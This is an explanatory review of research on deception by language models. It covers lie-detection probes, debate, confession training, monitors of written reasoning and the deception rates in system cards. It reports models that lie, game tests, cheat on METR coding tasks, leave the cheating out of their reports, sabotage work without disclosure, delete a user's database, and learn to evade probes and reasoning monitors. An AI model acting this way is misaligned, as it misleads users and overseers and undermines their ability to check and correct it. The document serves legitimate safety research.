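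Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a short set of rules against covert action before acting. Across varied tests unlike those used in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious cases remained.

The fall in covert actions is hard to interpret because the models often recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes mentioned it in their written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the researchers made the models more aware of being evaluated, and more common when they made them less aware. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the fall.

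A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 10% of other cases. Testers will measure a rate of 5.5% if it recognises half of the tests, and 1.9% if it recognises nine in ten. The measured rate falls by about two thirds, although the model is no more honest in the cases it does not recognise as tests.

The trainers of Hubinger and colleagues' robot faced this problem, but a model could also behave better in tests without planning anything. It may have learned in training to be cautious in certain kinds of situations.

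Recognizing a test could also make a model lie more, since it may take the scenario for fiction in which nobody would come to harm. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out silly or plainly fictional scenarios and by having people write the prompts. They thought that stock names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" would reveal that a scenario was invented. Realistic details help only as long as the model cannot tell the scenario from a real one, and more capable models will probably be better at telling.

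### Anecdotes, leading prompts and missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers read too much into striking moments and attributed human traits to the animals. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of AI deception risk the same mistakes when they rely on anecdotes, use prompts that lead the model towards deception, or lack a control condition to show how often the behaviour occurs anyway.

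During a safety evaluation before its release in 2023, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with impaired vision so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out computer programs. Taylor and Bergen note that nobody had told it to deceive the worker. The episode shows that GPT-4 could lie in this way, but one conversation is not enough to establish how often it would do so or what prompted the lie.

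Taylor and Bergen designed their games partly in response to this criticism. They made their predictions in advance and compared conditions that differed in only one respect. They claim only that the models send false messages more often when such messages are useful, not that the models have intentions or scheme to pursue their own goals. They define deception by its function, as biologists do when they study false signals in animals.

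The criticism of leading prompts is well founded. In KnownLieBench, models lied almost three times as often on average when instructed to lie as when given only an incentive. The instruction came with a deceptive role and worked examples, so the comparison does not isolate the instruction's effect. Scale Labs reports that 15% to 25% of items in most MASK categories, and around half in the disinformation category, contain a direct request for the model to contradict what it holds true. A model that lies on those items may only be following instructions.

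Wen and colleagues also criticize earlier work in which many researchers made models misleading on purpose, using special prompts, malicious training examples or rewards designed to be easy to exploit, and hoped that the findings would apply to ordinary models. Wen and colleagues used common training methods and never asked for deception, so their result is harder to dismiss as a product of the prompt.

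KnownLieBench answers several of the objections. It has a version with no conflicting incentive, it checks beforehand that the model knows the rule, and it includes 48 cases in which refusing the customer is correct, to test whether the judge can tell a justified refusal from a lie. The role-play objection still applies, because a model that denies a refund may be acting as it expects a company's agent to act. However, companies give customer-service models such roles in practice.

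## Experiments on detecting lies by language models

KnownLieBench could identify a model's lie about a refund because its testers had written the refund policy. Operators often have no such record to compare an answer with. They can try to look for signs of lying in the model's internal states or in its answers to further questions. They can also try to check the claim itself, with help from a second model if it is too hard to check alone.

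### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. Researchers call these numbers *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Building one to detect dishonesty takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect honest and dishonest outputs, for example by telling the model to be truthful in some conversations and to deceive in others.
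2. They record the activations for each output, usually at one of the model's many layers.
3. They fit a linear classifier, which gives an output the score w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ. The a's are the activations, and the w's are weights chosen so that dishonest outputs score higher than honest ones.
4. They run the probe on ordinary answers that they assume to be honest, and set a threshold that only a small share of these, often 1%, exceed. This share is the false alarm rate.

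The best-known example is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained their probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe detected 95–99% of deceptive answers in its test scenarios, with a false alarm rate of 1%, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025).

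In a replication, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) noticed that the probe averages its scores over a whole answer, but that the published code set the threshold using the scores of separate words, pooled across all the ordinary answers. When they set the threshold using whole answers instead, the share of lies caught fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. This implies that the original threshold was too low and that the true false alarm rate was above 1%.

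### When lies are rare

If lies are rare, a detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will still flag more honest answers than lies. For example, if one answer in a thousand is a lie, then out of 100,000 answers the detector flags 95 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are lies.

Catching every lie would barely change this figure, but reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A second detector with the original error rates would help even more if the two made mistakes independently. About 90 lies and 10 honest answers would then set off both detectors. But two probes trained on similar examples probably make many of the same mistakes.

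The first detector could still help an operator choose which answers to check. The 1,094 flagged answers would include 95 lies, whereas the same number picked at random would include about one. But she would need some way of recognising the lies, which usually means checking the claims.

### Harder tests

An operator can also look for lies without access to a model's activations. In 2023, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues asked models a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, and trained a classifier on the answers. Cooney and colleagues report that the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Polygraphs have an AUROC of about 0.86 in the median laboratory study.

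Both kinds of detector did worse on more varied lies. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) assembled Liars' Bench, a collection that includes lies models tell when prompted and lies researchers trained them to tell. One of its models acts as though it knows the user's gender but denies this when asked. Cooney and colleagues report that in many parts of the collection, neither the probe nor the unrelated questions did much better than guessing.

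*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared a wide range of methods in five settings. Two settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, and three used models trained to lie or conceal something. In one, the user's message contains a coded instruction, which the model follows while denying that it knows of any such instruction. A tester who can't read the code can't tell that the denial is false, but the model evidently can read it. The researchers did not let any method learn from labelled examples of the lies it would face, because an operator who needs a lie detector usually doesn't have such examples.

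Wang and colleagues' simplest method was to quote a conversation back to the model that had produced it and ask whether it contained falsehoods. This did well, scoring 0.82, and extra training in honesty raised the score to 0.88. Probes did badly in the first two settings where the researchers tried them, so the researchers stopped using them.

The models exposed their own lies because they had learned to lie in particular situations, but not to maintain those lies when the same text came up elsewhere. A model that lied consistently across situations would be harder to catch this way, and Wang and colleagues did not try hard to build one.

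Most of these classifiers also flagged about 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary requests. If only one answer in a thousand were a lie, at least 98% of those flags would be wrong. But Wang and colleagues count as dishonest any falsehood that the model can recognise, including a careless mistake, and they think the true rate by that definition may be close to 5%.

### Newer models and trained-in lies

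Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether lies get harder to detect as models improve. They told 31 openly available models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. All four types of detector worked better on more capable models, which is encouraging because such models might be expected to hide lies better. But the models were lying on instruction, and although half of the instructions also told them to keep up the lie if challenged, none told them to hide it in their written reasoning, which one of the detectors could read.

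The researchers then trained 13 models, based on two recent versions of Qwen, to hide something. One type of model treats the user as a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it uses the feminine form of the verb, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers no. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

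| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The second probe did better, perhaps because the follow-up question is about honesty. When the researchers produced the gender behaviour with instructions instead of training, this probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to have weakened the signal. The other two detectors did badly on the gender lies, whether they were produced by training or by instructions.

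The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the suspect's written reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. The test favoured this detector because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that came to lie in some other way might not write down its reasons.

Training a detector on more kinds of lies did not solve the problem either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, including false facts, flattery and deliberately bad chess. They used half of the types of lie to train models to say whether they had lied, then tested the models on both halves. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better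 than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained on one kind of claimed inability could recognise another, but detectors trained on false facts did not recognise lies told in a role. The detectors had apparently learned the surface features of each type of lie.

Hopkins and colleagues also asked a larger model, Qwen3-235B, about the lies, and it scored 0.98–0.99 with no special training. In some versions of the question, it could also read the instructions that had put pressure on the liar, which makes the task much easier. Investigators also judge people more accurately when they know the speaker's motive. An operator often knows what instructions a model has received, but not what goals it may have picked up in training.

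### Why detectors are hard to validate

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires examples known to be lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody has a trustworthy set of the lies that matter most, in which a model deliberately misleads its developers or users to achieve a goal. The paper identifies three difficulties in labelling the examples that do exist.

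Deception may be a reflex rather than planned. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, so it learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This misleads anyone who reads the summaries, but the model may not have planned to mislead them. A detector that correctly recognised planned deception might not flag these summaries, and a tester would have to decide whether to count that as an error.

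A second difficulty is role-play, since a model told to act as a company's spokesman may be following a fictional script rather than lying. A third is that a prompt can change what a model treats as true. Testers often infer a lie when a model gives one answer when asked neutrally and another under pressure, but both answers may be honest if the prompt has changed the model's belief.

These difficulties affect the published results. Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector's low score on such models may mean that the detector failed or that the models were not lying.

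Researchers have tried several ways around the problem, and Smith and colleagues think each helps but none is enough. Researchers can look for statements that a model represents as false, without considering its intentions. They can rely on its written reasoning, as long as models reason openly. They can train models to lie, as Cooney and colleagues did, or hope that a detector built on simple lies will also work on complicated ones.

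Researchers can also look for falsehoods that arose outside the laboratory, which are more natural than lies made for an experiment. Samuel Marks, Neel Nanda and others (2026) tested detectors on openly available Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they seem to have the knowledge. However, a model that repeats these falsehoods may be doing so automatically.

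Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in any such test. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it said, the tester must already have found the lie by some other method. Test collections therefore contain only lies that some method can find. Files of exposed fraud and polygraph studies that rely on confessions have a similar bias. A detector's accuracy on lies that no other method can find remains unknown.

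### Debate

Checking whether a model's claim is true does not require knowing what the model believes, but the person checking may know less than the model. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a solution. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. Developers could then train the models to win debates.

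Debate relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. Suppose a model falsely claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $1 million, and the judge has no time to add them up. The opponent asks the model for the totals of the first and second halves. If these add up to $1 million, at least one must be wrong. The opponent, who knows the correct figures, picks out a wrong total and asks the model to split it again. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read. In the inspection game, easier checks made lying rarer, and an opponent who finds the false invoice makes checking much easier.

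Many arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater may give a long argument whose conclusion the opponent knows to be false without being able to find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen and others have designed a form of debate that reduces this risk in theory. A dishonest debater might also win by exploiting the judge's prejudices, or by making a simple falsehood sound better than a complicated truth.

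In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, so some of the benefit may have come from quoting the text rather than from exposing bad arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the judge see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem to which the researchers knew the answer, a second model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

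In three of five combinations of models, adding a critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with letting the first model argue for its solution unopposed. The scores give equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and they rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two combinations.

The critic helped when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge tested its claims. For example, if a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through the program with that input. In the two unsuccessful combinations, the judges checked much less once a critic had commented and treated its objection as one more opinion to summarise, so they were again relying on a speaker's word. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation fits the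 theory.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism worked as well as a longer exchange. This supports the idea that someone who knows the flaw can point it out quickly, but it also suggests that the back-and-forth of a debate may be unnecessary for problems of this kind.

The latest results with human judges are modestly favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the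 judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The improvement is statistically significant (P = 0.028), but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, presumably with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but a developer who graded a model by these verdicts would still often reward falsehoods.

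Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, a judge who began with the correct general belief but was in the minority often gave way to the others, and this happened more often than a mistaken judge adopted the right answer. The false position may have been more persuasive in these panels, contrary to the assumption behind debate. The pattern reversed when the judges differed from one another.

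*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support for the assumption, since it found that models persuade better when they defend positions they agree with. However, it used subjective questions with no correct answer, so it doesn't show that truth has an advantage over falsehood.

Few experiments have trained models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. The model trained this way exploited the judge's weaknesses less than a model trained without an opponent. Carro and colleagues describe related work in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

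### Training models to confess

A developer can also try to make models report their own lies. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give a separate confession after each answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confession's honesty grade did not depend on how well the model had done the task, and that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

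Grading the confession separately from the answer changes the incentive. The coding assistant described earlier earns 1 for a false claim of success if the grader believes it and 0.2 for admitting failure. If it can claim success, keep that grade and earn more by confessing afterwards, it has no reason to lie in the confession. The dean in Carson's example created the opposite incentive by punishing only students who confessed. Confessions don't make the first answer more honest, though, so they help only if somebody reads them.

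Someone also has to grade the confessions during training. If graders can recognise an honest confession only when they could have found the misbehaviour themselves, a model might learn to confess only what they would find. Developers have to hope that honesty about simple matters carries over to hidden ones, and there is some evidence that it can. *Split Personality Training* describes another study in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on easy questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals. Wang and colleagues found that training on confessions and similar honest answers raised the share of honest answers in their five settings from 27% to 52%, and that suitable prompts raised it further, to 65%.

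Another approach is to give the model a separate honest "personality". Wang and colleagues tried this within a single set of weights, but the two personalities influenced each other, and the model still sometimes lied in its honest mode. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest personality in a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main task. Training these weights therefore can't change how the model normally behaves, but the honest personality's reports may still be incomplete.

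### Using detectors in training

In most of these tests, the model was not rewarded for fooling the detector. That changes if a developer uses the detector to grade the model during training. The model may become honest, or it may learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave ran experiments on small Llama models. Each model received background information and a question about it, and could answer truthfully or contradict that information. A probe trained on a few labelled examples served as the lie detector. The grades imitated those of hurried graders who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector warns them. An undetected lie earned 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1.

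If the probe catches a lie with probability q, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q. In theory, honesty should therefore bring a higher reward than lying whenever q is above 1/3. But under one common training method, models became overwhelmingly deceptive when the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The probe's accuracy was measured on the original set of lies, and the trained models told different ones. If a model finds lies that the probe catches only one time in ten, the average reward for lying is 1.7, regardless of the probe's original accuracy. Wen and colleagues' human graders had the same problem.

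Three things made honesty more likely:

- **An accurate detector.** A probe that caught over 90% of lies left few undetected ones for training to reward.
- **Less room to experiment.** A model that writes many answers and receives a grade for each can discover what gets past the probe. When models instead learned from a fixed collection of answers, fewer than 25% of their answers were deceptive with realistic detectors.
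- **A link to an honest model.** Penalising the model for moving too far from an honest starting point also reduced deception, even with a less accurate probe.

In Min and Ederer's model, better detection could lead to more lying because liars faced no penalty when caught, whereas the Llama models lost marks for every detected lie. Neither that model nor the simple theory allows the sender to learn which lies the detector misses, but in this experiment, whether the Llama models learned this determined whether they were honest or deceptive.

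The experiment used small models, one set of questions and simulated graders. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger models. Probes may be more accurate on them, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade a probe. Keeping a leading model close to its starting point may also be impractical, since developers increasingly let models change a good deal during training.

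Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of training, to check whether the model has learned to evade the first. This works only if the second detector doesn't miss the same lies. Even then, if developers keep adjusting the training until the second detector's alarms stop, they may end up choosing a model that evades both.

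## False reports by AI systems in use

OpenAI tries to measure how often its models deceive people in ordinary use. Its reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and a second language model, the monitor, reads this text and flags signs of deception. Like a probe, the monitor examines the speaker, but it uses the model's words instead of its activations. OpenAI publishes the results in *system cards*, documents that developers release with new models to describe their tests and the models' risks.

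### Deception rates in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't require the model to have a goal or the user to believe the reply. Examples in the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) include false claims about what a tool returned, false claims that work is going on in the background, invented facts or citations, and answers that sound more confident than the reasoning behind them.

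The table shows what OpenAI has reported for successive reasoning models.

| Model | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Conversations typical of real use | About 4.8% of replies flagged |
| GPT-5 | Conversations typical of real use | About 2.1% of replies flagged |
| GPT-5.2 | Trial with real users before release | 1.6% of replies deceptive |
| GPT-5.4 | Old conversations, with a new last reply | Separate rates for each category |
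| GPT-5.5 | Old conversations, with a new last reply | Some categories higher than GPT-5.4, others lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Old conversations, with a new last reply | About 30% less misreporting of completed work than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks from inside OpenAI | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI credits its training for much of the fall in deception between o3 and GPT-5. It gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. In a test with missing images, o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and GPT-5 9%. This is good evidence that rewarding admissions of failure reduces deception, at least on the kinds of task used in training.

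OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to make up answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts required a format, such as a single whole number, that left no room to say the image was missing.

The later results are not comparable with the first three. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), researchers took conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 replace the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. They also added categories that many people wouldn't call deception, such as asking for unnecessary confirmation. So we can't tell from the published figures whether the overall rate has risen or fallen since GPT-5.2.

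Replaying old conversations lets a developer look for problems before anyone uses the new model, but the resulting estimates are imprecise. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. A predicted rate of 60 in 100,000 could easily be 40 or 90. Comparing one replay with another removes some of this error. Even so, the 30% improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol is tentative, because OpenAI used a lenient test of statistical significance and did not correct for testing many categories at once.

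### Mistakes, false alarms and deception

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI tested its deception monitor on a set of labelled conversations. The monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags will be lower in real use if deception is rarer there than in the test set.

If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, nearly half of its flags on GPT-5's replies would be false alarms, and about 1.3% of those replies would be deceptive rather than 2.1%. The rate for o3 would hardly change, at about 4.6%. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 would therefore be larger than the raw figures suggest.

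Some flags are debatable even when the monitor has read the reasoning correctly. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when instructed to, but in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. OpenAI saw an apparent rise in invented facts with GPT-5.5, but suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms. Presumably a correct reply can look invented once the details it refers to are gone.

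According to OpenAI, 4.8% of GPT-5's replies contained at least one major factual error when web browsing was on, compared with 22.0% of o3's. GPT-5's users were therefore more than twice as likely to receive a major error as a reply that the monitor would flag for deception. Another language model counted the errors by looking facts up on the web, and it agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims.

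The difference between a mistake and a lie matters to developers, because better information can correct a mistake but won't stop a model from claiming to have run a test it skipped. Reading the model's reasoning helps only with lies.

### Claims that people tested

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. The agent told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. He could therefore find out that the report was false without judging whether the agent was honest. The episode is poor evidence of deception, because the agent may have been wrong about what the restore function could do.

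A case from inside OpenAI is better documented. According to a monitor's summary that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. When challenged, the model looked at the script and found that it simply contained the expected answer, which an integral was supposed to produce but never had.

This case combines the two kinds of evidence. The script shows that the claim was false, but not whether the model lied or made an honest mistake. The evidence that the model knew the claim was false comes from the monitor, which judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning. Someone with only the finished draft would have had neither kind of evidence, and a reader who trusted the word "verified" would have had no reason to open the script.

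OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though it had done work that was already in a project. A record of who changed each file would show who did the work, but not whether the model had lost track of this or was deliberately claiming credit.

### Reports that leave out cheating

Forkast reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated and then left this out of its summary for the user, or played it down, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. In tests where the model continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it 76% of the time.

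Many of these summaries may have been misleading truths, which list other steps the model took but omit the one that mattered. Monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable here than those that read its reasoning.

Cheating can also turn a test score into a false report. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

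METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model found hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
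| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest number could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. It could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. A model that cheated as often but hid it better would have scored higher and seemed more honest.

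METR therefore turned to scores on other tests and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the check was only partly independent. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

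### How far to trust written reasoning

The strongest evidence of deliberate deception in these cases comes from the models' written reasoning. That evidence is reliable only to the extent that the reasoning is candid and complete, and OpenAI has found several ways in which it is not.

A model can give a dishonest answer after reasoning that looks honest. In tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often mentioned the fault, treated it as temporary and included a plan to disclose it. The final answer might then present unverified work as finished. A monitor has to read the answer as well as the reasoning to catch this.

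A model can also fail to mention something that influenced its answer. In one test for OpenAI, GPT-5.5 answered medical questions that included the patient's guess at the diagnosis. The model treated the guess cautiously in its reasoning and didn't cite it as evidence, but the guess still made it more likely to choose that diagnosis. This effect was visible only across many answers. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, since people can also be swayed by a suggestion without noticing.

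Models might also learn to write reasoning that suits a monitor. To check for this, OpenAI tests whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. On reasoning of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3%. Both rates are low, but the increase appeared on all five sets of questions OpenAI tried.

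In September 2026 OpenAI reported a larger change, a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, according to the model's system card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

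OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. Because the model can hide misconduct when told to, a clean record from the monitor is weaker evidence of good behavior than before, though this ability is not evidence that the model hides misconduct unprompted.

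This makes the main figure in Astra's favour hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and raises no false alarms. If it catches only 40% of Astra's, Astra misbehaves as often as Sol. If it catches 60%, Astra misbehaves about a third less often, and the flag counts overstate the improvement.

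Results that don't depend on the model's reasoning are more convincing. OpenAI reports that in realistic tests of browsing and office work, Astra was much less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. A tester can find a missing file or an unexpected payment without knowing what the model was thinking. But a model that recognised the tests might have behaved better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research could not rule this out even for GPT-5, as it explains in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

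In June, METR wrote that it found GPT-5.6 Sol's faults somewhat reassuring because they were so obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. It said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI had shared with METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

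METR's position that both visible faults and their absence can count against a model is reasonable if outsiders can find out why the faults disappeared. METR says this would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a normal evaluation before release doesn't provide. It also approves of OpenAI's policy of not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning. Such penalties could teach a model to leave the penalised content out of its reasoning, much as Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell lies that the researchers' probe missed.

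### Falsehoods that no monitor is looking for

A monitor's instructions describe the misbehaviour it should look for. OpenAI tested how much this matters by deleting most or all of the description of one known kind of misbehaviour and rerunning the monitor on serious examples from real use, which OpenAI rates as level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Without the full description, the monitor still rated 95% of the examples at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. So if a new model deceived people in an unforeseen way, the monitor would probably detect something, but most cases might never reach a person. OpenAI says it is building further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

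The monitor, when given its full instructions, recognised 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts and 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. As with records of exposed fraud, these sets contain only cases that somebody had already found.

The published rates also exclude models that don't write out their reasoning or whose reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI points out that these models may deceive people just as often, but that this is much harder to study. For the models it did study, OpenAI itself chose the conversations, defined deception, built the monitor and published the results. Outsiders could check a random sample of replies, including ones no monitor had flagged, against independent evidence, but only if a developer or its users gave them the conversations.
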